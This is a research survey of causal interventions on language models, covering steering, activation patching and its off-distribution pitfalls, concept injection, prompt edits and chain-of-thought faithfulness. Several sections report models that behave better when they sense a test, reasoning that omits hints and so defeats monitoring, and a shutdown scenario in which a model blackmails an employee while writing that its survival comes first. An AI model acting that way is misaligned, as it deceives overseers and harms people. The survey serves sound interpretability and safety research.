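Researchers also cannot easily tell in advance which vectors will work. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) tested 50 behaviours and found that the separation between the activations for positive and negative examples explained only 0.2 per cent of the variation in steering performance, although wider separation could reasonably be expected to make steering work better.

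Adding a direction that detects a behaviour can even make that behaviour less likely. This happens in a variant of the earlier example where h₁ and h₂ are both +1 for plural subjects and −1 for singular ones, and the logit difference is 4h₁ − h₂. Here h₂ identifies plurals perfectly, but increasing it favours "is". *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* compared 45 vectors of this kind with 45 regular ones. It proposes checking how later attention heads respond to decide when to reverse a vector's sign, which avoids generating text to test every candidate.

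Muratore and Mathis instead learn directions from their effects. They list the possible answers, specify which one an intervention should produce, and use training to search for a small set of directions that produces it. The method produced the requested answer in 94.8 per cent of held-out cases, but as with distributed alignment search, this success may come from the search itself.

A written instruction often works better than steering. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) examines a model that produces a marker more often when a prompt looks like a test. Telling the model that the scenario was not an evaluation reduced the marker almost to zero on every dataset, and steering vectors were less effective. Telling it that it was in deployment had a much weaker effect, perhaps because developers can also test a deployed model.

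### Suppressing the representation of being tested

Language models sometimes recognise that a scenario is a test. If a model behaves better when it does, the test overstates how well it will behave in ordinary use. To try to find out how the model would act in the same scenario if it didn't recognise the test, some researchers steer against its internal representation of being tested.

In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed*, Hua and colleagues (2026) tested steering on a model whose behavior in deployment they already knew. They had trained it to write type hints, which are optional notes in Python code, more often during evaluation than in deployment. Steering made the model behave during evaluation as it did in deployment. They had built the steering vector from the original model, before this training, so the vector could not simply have captured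 the new habit. The result shows that the method can work, at least for a harmless habit that the researchers trained into the model themselves.

Nobody has such an answer key for a commercial model. Anthropic applied the method to its model Claude Opus 4.6 and described the results in the system card, a report on the model's testing. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes the main finding that suppressing the representation led to "modest increases in certain forms of misaligned behavior", particularly cooperation with misuse and harmful instructions from whoever had set the model up. Effects on other evaluations were limited.

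Anthropic offered two interpretations. Opus 4.6 may be more willing to assist real users with misuse than the tests suggest, or considering whether a request is a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse. In the second case, it would do the same with real users, and the tests would not be misleading. Mowshowitz objects that finding out which is right should not be very hard. One step would be to check whether the same representation is active when real users attempt misuse.

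He also notes that steering reduced the model's remarks about being tested but had much less effect on awareness the model did not express. The intervention may therefore not have created the condition the researchers wanted to study.

Results can also depend on the choice of vector. According to an online summary of Hua and colleagues' paper, Anthropic found that one vector eliminated a model's remarks about being tested without changing how often it misbehaved, while another raised the rate of misbehaviour to 8 per cent. Researchers cannot tell which result is closer to the truth without knowing how the model behaves in deployment.

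A change in behaviour after steering is not enough to show that evaluation awareness had been holding the behaviour back. The UK AI Security Institute replicated the Opus 4.6 method in a scenario where a model can resort to blackmail, steering at all layers at once, as Anthropic had. It monitored mathematics and tool use to check that steering was not badly damaging the model. According to gentic.news, control vectors changed behaviour as much as vectors designed to target evaluation awareness. To show that evaluation awareness was responsible, the effect of the targeted vectors must be clearly larger than that of the controls.

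More recent system cards rely heavily on reading activations. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes a tool that translates an activation into a sentence. In a long simulated conversation with an emotionally dependent user, the translations described the exchange as a graded exercise, although nobody had mentioned grading. Such translations are useful for finding cases to investigate, but reading activations is observation rather than intervention.

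The LessWrong user cheema (2026) makes a similar complaint about the card for Mythos 5.2 in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. An automated judge found that internal awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice in 43 per cent of the model's audit transcripts, up from 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1. But cheema finds little or no estimate of how much the awareness improved or worsened behaviour.

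### Injecting a concept and asking the model about it

Steering can also test whether a model's statements about its own internal state depend on that state. In *concept injection*, the experimenter adds the vector for a concept such as "bread" and asks the model whether it detects an injected thought. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) defines three measures:

- The *hit rate* is the share of trials with an injection in which the model reports one.
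- The *false-alarm rate* is the share of trials without an injection in which it reports one.
- The *introspection rate* is the share of trials with an injection in which it both reports one and names the concept.

Jack Lindsey of Anthropic introduced the experiment in 2025. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept in about 20 per cent of trials, and it almost never reported an injection when there was none.

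A low false-alarm rate alone does not show that a model can detect an injected vector, because the vector may make the model more likely to say "yes" to any question. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) tested this in small open models by measuring how far an injection shifted the logits from "No" towards "Yes". The shift was no larger for the question about injected thoughts than for control questions, so a general bias towards "yes" explained the apparent detection. According to the paper, larger models may not have this problem.

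Naming the concept has a similar weakness, since a vector for bread makes a model more likely to mention bread whatever the question. *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) therefore compares two prompts in models that process both images and text. One asks about injected thoughts, while the other asks for the first word that comes to mind. The results for Qwen3-VL-8B show how far detection and naming can come apart:

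| Measure | Rate |
|---|---|
| Reports an injection after a concept vector | 61% |
| Reports an injection after a random vector | 9% |
| Reports an injection when there is none | 0% |
| Names the concept when asked about injected thoughts | 3.3% |
| Names the concept when asked for the first word that comes to mind | 8.7% |

Concept injections did not make models more likely to answer "yes" to unrelated questions whose correct answer was "no", so a general bias toward "yes" is unlikely to explain the results here. Qwen3-VL-8B responds to something about the concept vectors that random vectors mostly lack, but it can rarely identify the concept. Of the models that followed the second prompt, only Gemma-3-27B named the concept more often when asked about its thoughts.

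*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* also concludes, from tens of thousands of trials with 821 concepts, that detecting an injection does not depend on access to its content. Its detection rates exclude garbled and irrelevant answers, so they overstate how often a strong injection produces a usable report.

*Steering Awareness* (2025) adds a control for suggestion by injecting one concept while the prompt names another. To answer correctly, the model has to identify the injected concept and reject the suggested one. *Latent Introspection* finds that models can detect an injection even when it stops before they generate any text. The injection can then affect the answer only through the altered activations at earlier positions, which later attention heads can still read.

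## When an intervention creates a state the network never reaches on its own

Researchers use patching, ablation and steering to change a network's internal state, then draw conclusions about how the network works without intervention. These conclusions assume that the network's ordinary mechanism still runs from the altered state. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, call this assumption fundamental and note that researchers often don't test it. It is clearly at risk in experiments that multiply a feature's activation by up to 15, but much less extreme changes can also produce an *off-distribution state*, one that no ordinary input produces.

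### How ordinary values combine into an unusual state

Patching looks safer than steering because every number it inserts comes from a real run. Grant and colleagues prove that this is not enough. Suppose a layer has two activations which, on ordinary inputs, fill a disc of radius r around zero. The points (r, 0) and (0, r) both lie on its edge. An experimenter who takes the first coordinate from (r, 0) and the second from (0, r) gets (r, r), whose distance from the centre is

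√(r² + r²) = √2 · r ≈ 1.41r.

The network produces each of these values on some input, but never both together.

Patching is certain to keep activations inside a given set only if the set contains every combination of the values its coordinates can take. A convex set (one without holes or dents) meets this condition only if it is a box with sides parallel to the axes, such as an upright rectangle, so balls, ellipses and tilted boxes don't meet it. Activations in trained networks tend to vary together, so they are unlikely to fill such a box.

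The theorem guarantees only that some patches leave the set. If ordinary activations cover the disc evenly and the experimenter picks two of them at random, the combined point falls outside the disc less than 10 per cent of the time.

Grant and colleagues also measured how far three methods shift activations in language models: adding a difference of means, replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of them, and swapping activations along directions learned by distributed alignment search. Their main measure was the *earth mover's distance*, which is roughly how far the points in one set have to move, on average, to match another set. With all three methods, the altered activations were further from ordinary ones than two sets of ordinary activations were from each other. They stress that this shows only that a shift occurs, and that conclusions drawn with these methods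 may still be correct.

*Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (Luo, Feng and colleagues, 2026) measures how far sparse autoencoder reconstructions are from real activations, using a distance that compares the averages and spreads of two sets of activations. In a Llama model with 1 billion weights, the distance was 1.99, compared with 0.22 between two samples of real activations. In an 8-billion-weight model, the distances were 6.91 and 2.60.

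### Shifts that later layers ignore

If W is the next layer's weight matrix, adding v to the activation h makes no difference to what that layer computes when

W(h + v) = Wh,

which means that Wv = 0. The vectors with this property make up the *null space* of W. For example, if the rows of W are (1, −1) and (2, −2), then v = (1, 1) is in the null space, because each row multiplies it to 0. The same idea extends to everything downstream. If f stands for all the remaining layers and f(h + v) = f(h), the shift cannot affect the output on that input.

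A shift can also be harmless when later layers do respond to the variable. Suppose they respond only to whether x₂ is positive, and x₂ is usually about 1 when x₁ is small and about 5 when x₁ is large. Copying x₂ = 1 into a run with a large x₁ creates a pair the network has never produced, but the output stays the same because x₂ is still positive.

### A unit that fires only on the patched state

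Grant and colleagues illustrate a harmful shift with a small network that sorts inputs into classes A and B. Four activations a, b, c and d feed three hidden units:

u₁ = max(0, 0.75a + 0.25b + 0.5d − 0.5)

u₂ = max(0, b − 0.5)

u₃ = max(0, a + b − c − d)

The network answers A if the sum of the three is positive. Each class has two ordinary states. The average A state minus the average B state is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), and a researcher adds this vector to the B states to turn them into A.

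| State | (a, b, c, d) | u₁ | u₂ | u₃ | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, first | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |
| A, second | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | A |
| B, first | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| B, second | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| B, first, plus the vector | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | A |
| B, second, plus the vector | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |

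The intervention works on both B states. On the first, the answer comes entirely from u₃, which is 0 on every ordinary state. Grant and colleagues call a part like u₃ a *hidden pathway*. On the second, the answer comes from u₁, which also produces it for one of the ordinary A states. A researcher who looked only at the answers could not tell the two cases apart.

One suggested safeguard is to move the altered state to the nearest mixture of ordinary A states. This switches u₃ off, and the network no longer answers A. But averages of real activations can be off-distribution too. The nearest mixture, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), is not an ordinary state, and the network does not classify it as A even though it lies halfway between two A states.

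The same patch can change behaviour that the test does not measure. Suppose the network has a third answer, C, and a number k that depends on the context. The scores are now u₁ + u₂ + 0.5u₃ for A, 0.25 for B and u₃ + k − 1 for C, with ties between A and B going to A. On the first patched state, A scores 0.25 and C scores k − 0.5. If k is 0 in every test prompt, the network answers A, as the researcher expects. When k is 1, it answers C, but an ordinary state would produce C only if k exceeded 1.25. Ruling out such *dormant behavioural changes* would require testing every context, which Grant and colleagues accept is infeasible. They recommend testing interventions in varied contexts and reporting any shift outside the null space.

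### Why harm depends on the claim

Whether the shift through u₃ is harmful depends on what the researcher concludes from it. Like steering, the patch shows that the added vector can control the answer, but not that the network normally recognises A through u₃. In a talk on their paper, Grant and colleagues distinguished finding *a* pathway that does something from finding *the* pathway that does it.

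Even a null-space shift is harmless only for some claims. Adding the vector (1, 1) to the input of the row (1, −1) changes the row's two products by +1 and −1. Their sum stays the same, so the shift doesn't affect a claim about the row's output, but a claim about either product alone would be wrong.

### The dispute over subspace patching

Researchers had already argued about hidden pathways in connection with *subspace patching*, which replaces an activation along one or a few directions and leaves the rest alone. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe a network that copies its input x to its output by way of three hidden units:

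h = (x, 0, x), output = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃ = x.

The unit h₁ is *disconnected* because no other part of the network uses its value. The unit h₂ is *dormant* because it could affect the output but is 0 on every input. Only h₃ carries the signal.

Now we patch from an input of 5 into an input of 1, along the direction halfway between h₁ and h₂. The two hidden states differ by (4, 0, 4), and the part along the chosen direction is (2, 2, 0). The patched state is (1, 0, 1) + (2, 2, 0) = (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. Swapping h₃ also gives 5, but this patch leaves h₃ unchanged. The inputs differ in h₁, which doesn't affect the output, and the patch uses that difference to change h₂, which does. Makelov and colleagues call this an *interpretability illusion*.

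They found a similar case in GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task. Each feedforward layer in this model computes 3,072 hidden numbers but adds only 768 to the residual stream, so at least three-quarters of the hidden dimensions are in the null space of its output matrix. They used distributed alignment search to find a direction in layer 8 that would make the model behave as if the two names had swapped places. The table gives the average reduction in the logit difference, where a value above 100 per cent means the preference reverses on average.

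| What they patched | Feedforward layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| The learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

Every direction in the residual stream is connected to something downstream, so the researchers removed the part of the patched direction that doesn't affect where the name-mover heads attend. This hardly changed the patch's effect. In the feedforward layer, most of the effect came from the disconnected part of the direction, and patching the entire layer slightly strengthened the correct answer. The researchers could find an effective direction even after replacing the layer's weights with random numbers, so finding one is poor evidence of what the layer has learned.

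The same mechanism may explain why editing a fact can work in a layer that does not store it. Makelov and colleagues showed that ROME's edits in layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL closely resembled interventions along a single direction, and that these interventions almost completely failed without their disconnected part.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". Ordinary activations vary along many directions, including some that later weights ignore, so a good direction usually has a disconnected part. Wu and colleagues apply the removal test to h₃, the unit that carries the signal. Removing its disconnected part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with this vector gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5 and keeps only 20 per cent of the original effect, so the test seems to reject the correct answer.

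This figure depends on how the remaining vector is scaled. Patching along a direction normally uses a vector of length 1. If the remaining vector is rescaled to that length, the output is 5 and none of the effect is lost, although Wu and colleagues say in a footnote that rescaling would make the loss worse. Their broader point still holds, because the "illusory" direction leaves a multiple of the same vector and also gives 5. The test cannot distinguish the two directions in a network with a single output. It is more informative in GPT-2, where the feedforward layer has 768 outputs.

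Wu and colleagues also object to how success is measured. They use interchange intervention accuracy, which was 4.2 per cent for the feedforward direction and 74.8 per cent for the residual-stream direction, and they interpret the low figure as a failure to find any relevant structure. A large relative drop in the logit difference can leave the answer unchanged, for instance when the right name's probability falls from 0.505 to 0.5025. But Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components often share a signal, so a component that removes half of the logit difference matters even if it never changes the answer on its own.

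Wu and colleagues also criticise a factual recall experiment in which Makelov and colleagues trained a direction on one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. A direction trained this way may only reproduce the source's answer, and would probably fail on other facts.

The two groups largely agree about GPT-2. Both find information about the position of the names in the residual stream after layer 8, and little sign of it in the feedforward layers. Wu and colleagues are right that a disconnected part is not enough reason to reject a direction, and that an algorithm that predicts the result of every swap gives real control over the network. But as Makelov and colleagues argue, this control is weak evidence about what happens in ordinary runs. In their small network, the patch succeeds every time, but only by setting h₂ to values that no input produces.

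Makelov and colleagues admit they have no definition of the true explanation. The feedforward layer might contain two signals that normally cancel, and the patch might change only one of them. They consider this unlikely because they expect such directions in almost every feedforward layer between two components that communicate through the residual stream. They advise searching for directions in the residual stream and checking them by more than their effect on the output.

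### Keeping interventions close to ordinary activations

The simplest remedy is resample ablation, which replaces a component's activation with its activation on another input. This always leaves the component itself in an ordinary state, but its combination with the rest of the network may still be unusual. For example, when researchers corrupted only the 26 indirect-object heads, the other heads were still processing a different sentence. Resampling a whole component is also less precise than testing a single direction.

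Grant and colleagues instead add a term to the training of distributed alignment search. For each swap, they collect ordinary activations that have the variable values the altered state is supposed to have, and average them to get a target h*. If ĥ is the altered state, the training minimises

search loss + ε · ½(‖ĥ − h*‖² − cos(ĥ, h*)),

where cos is the cosine between the two vectors and ε sets how much closeness to the target matters. In a Llama-based language model, small values of ε reduced the shift without lowering the accuracy of the swaps.

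They tested a modified version, which applies only to the directions being swapped, on artificial data with ten classes. The earth mover's distance was 0.007 after training on closeness alone, compared with 0.032 after training on behaviour alone, and accuracy stayed above 99 per cent. The resulting directions also worked better on classes outside the training set. Across 30 training runs, differences in the shift accounted for 73 per cent of the variation in accuracy on those classes.

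The method needs ordinary examples with exactly the right combination of values, and Grant and colleagues had to generate these specially for the language model. It also reduces both harmless and harmful shifts, so a small remaining shift could still activate a hidden pathway.

When steering a network, an experimenter can follow the shape of its ordinary activations. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, studied questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" in Llama-3.1-8B. The average activations for the seven answers form a loop. A straight line from one day to another cuts across the middle of the loop, and steering along it makes the model's probability jump between days that are not neighbours. Steering along a curve fitted to the loop moved the probability through the days in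 order. Across weekdays, months, letters and ages, steering along curves gave outputs that were on average 2.8 times closer to the model's ordinary outputs than steering along straight lines did. Each concept needs its own curve, though, and fitting one requires examples of the concept's values.

Luo and colleagues train a separate network to remove noise from activations, which avoids fitting each concept individually. They add noise to a steered activation, then use this network to clean it. The result is closer to an ordinary activation but keeps much of the steering effect, and the model's text is more fluent at the same concept strength. Training used one billion activations and took up to 5.6 days on a single graphics processor. The cleaning network processes each token separately, so it cannot detect unusual combinations across tokens.

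### Checking whether a success used the wrong mechanism

These remedies mostly assume that an altered state is safer when it is close to ordinary ones. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) tested whether distance from ordinary states can identify the harmful cases. They planted hidden pathways in four language models with 124 million to 7 billion weights. The pathways were inactive on every benchmark prompt, so the models' answers stayed the same, but an intervention could activate them. The researchers switched the pathways off to determine which successful interventions had depended on them.

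Liu and Chen scored each check by the chance that it would rank a success through a planted pathway as more suspicious than a genuine success, so guessing would score 0.5. On a task where the model chooses "he" or "she", the distance to the nearest ordinary activation scored between 0.21 and 0.46, worse than guessing. They suggest that a small, typical-looking change can switch the answer through a planted pathway, while genuine successes often need a larger change. Grant and colleagues had proposed a different check, which adds the unusual part of an altered state to ordinary states and looks for changes in the output. It scored from 0.23 to 0.87.

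Liu and Chen's own check repeats the altered run while holding each later neuron within the range it has in ordinary runs with the same answer, then measures how much of the logit difference disappears. The score was 0.82 to 1.00 when the pathway drove individual neurons out of their usual range. In the three larger models, it fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 when every neuron stayed within its range and only their combination was unusual, as in the disc example. Comparing the neurons' joint activity with that in similar ordinary runs helped in some models, but not reliably.

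Searches that learn a direction were especially likely to find the planted pathways. On the pronoun task, when the pathways drove neurons out of range, 81 to 100 per cent of the successes from distributed alignment search depended mainly on them. When Liu and Chen added a penalty for unusual downstream activity to the search in GPT-2, this share fell from at least 98.5 per cent to less than 5 per cent, while the success rate fell only from 94–98 per cent to 87–89 per cent. When the search was penalised but also barred from using the genuine direction, at least 92 per cent of the remaining successes still came from the pathway.

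Planted pathways cannot show how common the problem is in ordinary models. When Liu and Chen applied their downstream check to unmodified models, at most 0.8 per cent of successes from standard methods relied heavily on neurons outside their usual range. On subject–verb agreement in Qwen2.5-7B, however, the figure was about 30 per cent when the search could not use the most obvious directions. In the planted models, the same check caught 80 to 94 per cent of wrong-mechanism successes that pushed neurons out of range, but at most 2.6 per cent of those that used unusual combinations of ordinary values. The low rates in unmodified models are therefore reassuring only about successes that push neurons out of range.

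## Changing the input, the written reasoning or the training run

Researchers can also intervene on a language model without altering its activations directly, by editing the prompt, editing the reasoning the model writes before it answers, or changing how they train it. Patching and steering can create activations that no ordinary input would produce. Editing the prompt avoids this problem because the network computes every activation from text it could receive in ordinary use. However, a prompt edit doesn't show which part of the network responds, and it is hard to change one fact in a text without changing others.

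### Two prompts that differ in one fact

Researchers measure the effect of a fact by writing two prompts that differ only in that fact and comparing the answers. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of hints by giving three small models multiple-choice questions, either alone or followed by "A professor thinks the answer is (X). What do you think?" Other versions replaced the professor with "my friend" or "my dog". Models choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers. The researchers therefore ran each version 500 times on two of the models and 200 times on the third, for 800 pairs of question and hinted answer per model.

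They measured the change in log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the share of runs that gave the hinted answer. A hint that adds 1 to the log-odds raises p from 20 to 40 per cent or from 50 to 73 per cent, but only from 90 to 96 per cent. For values of p between 10 and 90 per cent, the average shift was about the same whatever p had been without the hint. The professor's hint had the largest effect, and the friend's and the dog's hints had nearly identical effects. Anyone who compared only the professor's hint with no hint might have attributed the whole effect to the professor's expertise.

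The size of the shift also did not match the source's stated reliability. Suppose a predictor picks the right one of four answers with probability r and otherwise picks a wrong one at random. Its choice should shift the log-odds of the chosen answer by ln(3r/(1 − r)), which is 0 when r is 25 per cent and negative below that. In the two models that Guo and colleagues tested this way, the log-odds rose substantially even when the prompt described the predictor as right 25 per cent of the time, or never. The letter's presence in the prompt does not by itself explain the rise, because "the answer is not (X)" lowered the log-odds.

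Changing a fact in the question needs more care. If an experimenter changes a patient from a woman to a man, a pregnancy test mentioned later no longer makes sense, and the answer may change for that reason. In *Walk the Talk?* (2025), a language model makes these edits. It is given a numbered list of the concepts in the question and told to change one, keep the rest, and then check whether the edited question is still coherent.

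### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

The text that a model writes before its answer is its *chain of thought*. Developers hope to monitor models by reading it, which works only if the text mentions what influences the answer. To test this, researchers insert a hint, select the runs in which the model switched to the hinted answer, and count how often its reasoning mentions the hint:

acknowledgement rate = switches with a mention / all switches.

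Turpin and colleagues introduced the test in 2023. They reordered the options in a prompt's example questions so that the right answer was always (A). *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) recounts that GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often picked the option that the pattern favoured, but their explanations never mentioned the reordering.

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran the test on 12 open-weight reasoning models. Each answered 498 questions once without a hint and once with each of six kinds of hint. The acknowledgement rate ranged from 39.7 per cent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues reported 25 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 per cent for DeepSeek-R1. The rates depend partly on how researchers identify a mention. Three methods of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

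*Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) examines whether the location of the hint matters. Its hints reveal a person's preferences on a question with no agreed answer. For example, a hint might show that the person is conservative before the model discusses a county vote on resettling refugees. The hint appears either in the user's message or in a tool result, as a short summary or as raw material such as emails. The researchers counted how many of the answers that followed the preference came with reasoning in which the model wrote that it had decided to tailor the answer.

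In all 15 models, this share was higher for hints in the user's message than for the same text in a tool result. The gap ranged from 8 percentage points in GLM 5.2 to 77 in OLMo 3.1-32B. The share was also higher for summaries than for raw material in every model.

Gema and colleagues ruled out several other explanations for these gaps:

- The models might not have understood the hints. The researchers asked 11 of them to identify the preference directly, and each was right more than 80 per cent of the time.
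- The models might have ignored tool results. But 43 to 58 per cent of answers followed the preference in each of the four conditions, pooled over the models.
- A model might have held the opinion anyway. The researchers counted a case only if the same model, with the same scenario and seed, took no firm position without the hint.

Comparing locations is the cleaner of the two comparisons because it changes only where the text appears and whether the transcript contains a tool call. Replacing a summary with raw emails changes the wording and format as well as how directly the text states the preference.

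Researchers disagree about what it means when a model's written reasoning doesn't mention a hint that influenced its answer. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that such reasoning may be incomplete rather than false, because a short text cannot report everything that influenced the computation. When they gave models a larger computing budget, the rate at which the models mentioned the hint rose to as much as 90 per cent in some settings. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* acknowledges that the test can overstate the problem but considers any notable amount of unfaithful reasoning dangerous. It describes a model that received a trigonometry problem with the hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote a derivation that included a cosine of 0.8 and ended at 4, but an analysis of its internal computation showed that it had worked backwards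 from the hint.

Most cases have no such analysis. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) therefore separates what the hint test shows from what researchers infer from it. The test shows that the answer differed when the hint was present and that the reasoning did not mention the hint. Researchers infer that the model settled on the answer first and wrote the reasoning to fit, but testing that inference requires intervening on the reasoning itself.

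### Cutting the reasoning short or corrupting it

Lanham and colleagues introduced several such interventions in 2023.

| Edit | What the experimenter does | What an unchanged answer suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Early answering | Stops the reasoning partway and makes the model answer | The model did not need the rest |
| Inserted error | Adds a wrong step and lets the model continue | The model ignored or corrected the error |
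| Paraphrase | Rewrites the reasoning in other words | The answer did not depend on the exact wording |

*Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) reports that cutting the reasoning short, or early answering, often left the answer unchanged, especially in larger models. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) points out that early answering tests whether the model needs its reasoning, while inserting an error tests whether wrong reasoning constrains what the model writes next. A model could need its reasoning and still recover from a mistake in it.

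*Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) produces errors in large numbers by telling a language model to act as an "evil mathematician" and write one plausible but wrong step in the style of the steps before it.

An answer may change after a cut simply because the missing part contained a number the model needed, leaving it to guess. *CRoS* (2026) compares its own training method with two that reward models for answers that change after cuts. Only 27 and 30 per cent of the reasoning texts from models trained with those two rewards explicitly derived the final answer, compared with 74 per cent under the *CRoS* method. This is probably because a model can earn the reward by writing less useful reasoning, which leaves its answers closer to guesses.

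### Replacing a sentence with one of the model's own

Early answering also misses sentences whose effect comes later. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, describe a model working out how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. Each base-16 digit corresponds to four binary digits, so the model's early reasoning points to 20. The right answer is 19, because 6 is 0110 in binary and the number's leading zero doesn't count. In sentence 13 of its reasoning, the model proposes converting the number to decimal, which leads to 419,430 and then to 19. If the experimenter forces an answer straight after sentence 13, the model hasn't done the conversion yet, so the sentence appears to make no difference.

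Bogdan and colleagues instead let the model finish its reasoning many times:

1. Keep everything before the sentence S, and let the model continue 100 times from there. Each continuation begins with a new sentence T.
2. Keep S as well, and let the model continue 100 times from after it.
3. Discard the continuations from step 1 in which T means nearly the same as S.
4. Compare the final answers without S to those with S by their KL divergence, the measure that ACDC applies to next-token probabilities.

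Suppose only two answers occur, and the right one appears in 60 per cent of runs without S and in 90 per cent with it. The importance of S is then 0.6 ln(0.6/0.9) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.1), or about 0.31.

The researchers applied this to 20 reasoning texts, averaging 144 sentences each, from a model with 14 billion weights. Sentences in which the model made a plan or expressed doubt about earlier steps had the highest importance. With forced answers, sentences in which it calculated had seemed the most important. Both results make sense if a plan largely determines the calculations that follow it, because the model will then usually repeat a calculation when it has to rewrite that sentence.

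With 100 runs on each side and evenly split answers, chance alone can easily produce a difference of about 14 percentage points, so small peaks in such measurements mean little. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) cites evidence that much of the apparent variation from one token to the next is sampling noise. It also searched reasoning texts for points whose value a fresh start could not match with the same total compute, and found them in only 1 of 178 cases. A sentence can therefore change the outcome of one attempt without being hard to replace.

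### Why handwritten sentences can mislead

Researchers often insert their own sentences into a model's reasoning, but the model might never write such sentences there itself. This is the textual equivalent of an off-distribution state. *Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces* (2026) reports that models often ignore inserted text even when it is the correct solution. In the paper's early runs, the model either ended its reasoning at once or started the next paragraph with a word like "Wait" and returned to its previous line of thought.

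In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) compared handwritten sentences with ones the model produced itself. In one test scenario, a model about to be shut down can blackmail an employee. In another, it can expose private information as a whistleblower. They inserted sentences that might discourage these actions, for example by raising doubts or ethical concerns. To get the model's own versions, they let it continue from the same point many times and kept the continuations with the intended meaning. The table gives the share of insertions that had no effect on the text immediately afterwards.

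| Source of the inserted sentence | Blackmail | Whistleblowing |
|---|---|---|
| The experimenters | 24.5% | 14.0% |
| Another model | 26.1% | 25.7% |
| The same model in another run | 27.6% | 17.8% |
| The same model, continuing from that point | 11.4% | 7.1% |

The effects on the final decision differed more. Sentences from other sources had effects close to zero, while some of the model's own sentences eliminated the behaviour. An experimenter who used only handwritten sentences could have concluded that the reasoning hardly matters. But a sentence of the model's own that expresses doubt may also contain a new plan, so part of its larger effect may come from content other than the doubt.

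Removing a sentence may not remove its idea, because the model may express it again a few sentences later, a problem similar to that of backup components. Macar and colleagues kept resampling until the idea stayed out of the whole text, and called the number of attempts the idea's *resilience*. In the blackmail scenario, models sometimes wrote that their own survival came first. These statements disappeared after about one to four attempts, and removing them had almost no effect on the decision, with a KL divergence of 0.001 to 0.003. Sentences that planned the blackmail had larger effects. These results are evidence that the written statements about survival do not cause the decision, but, as Macar and colleagues accept, they do not rule out an influence inside the network that the text does not express.

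They also used resampling to study how a hint affects the model's answer when its reasoning doesn't mention the hint. For each of 40 questions, they took reasoning in which the model had adopted a professor's wrong answer without mentioning the professor. They copied the first sentences into a prompt without the hint and let the model continue 100 times, then repeated this with progressively longer excerpts. The share of runs that ended in the hinted answer usually rose gradually, with no single sentence responsible. This is activation patching applied to text, with the reasoning as the mediator.

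Macar and colleagues conclude that the hint biases many small steps of genuine reasoning. The word "Wait", which often introduces a correction, appeared 30 per cent less often with a hint. The gradual rise alone is weaker evidence, because they selected texts that ended in the hinted answer. Any text that leads to an answer will tend to make that answer more likely when copied, with or without a hint.

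### Suppressing a structure while the network learns

Ablation shows whether a trained network needs a structure, but not whether the network needed it in order to learn. The structure may also appear alongside an ability without causing it. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, tested this on BERT, a language model that learns by filling in missing words. Some of BERT's attention heads specialise in grammatical relations. For example, when BERT has to fill in "nests" in a sentence about a bird that builds ugly nests, one head may attend to "ugly" and another to "builds".

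This pattern appears abruptly during training, and soon afterwards the model improves sharply at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. The order of events suggests that the pattern causes the improvement, but across networks trained from different random seeds, the strength of the pattern did not correlate with this ability.

Chen and colleagues added a term to the quantity that training minimises:

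total loss = ordinary loss + λ · (attention between grammatically related words).

A positive λ discourages the pattern and a negative one encourages it. Suppressing the pattern throughout training prevented the sharp improvement in grammar. Encouraging the pattern helped early on but made the final model worse. Suppressing it for only the first 3,000 steps gave a better model at 100,000 steps than ordinary training did, but the advantage was no longer significant after longer training. The researchers suggest that the pattern competes with other useful strategies the network could learn early.

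These results are good evidence that attention between related words matters for learning grammar. They are less conclusive about the specialised heads, because the penalty discourages direct attention between those words for any purpose.

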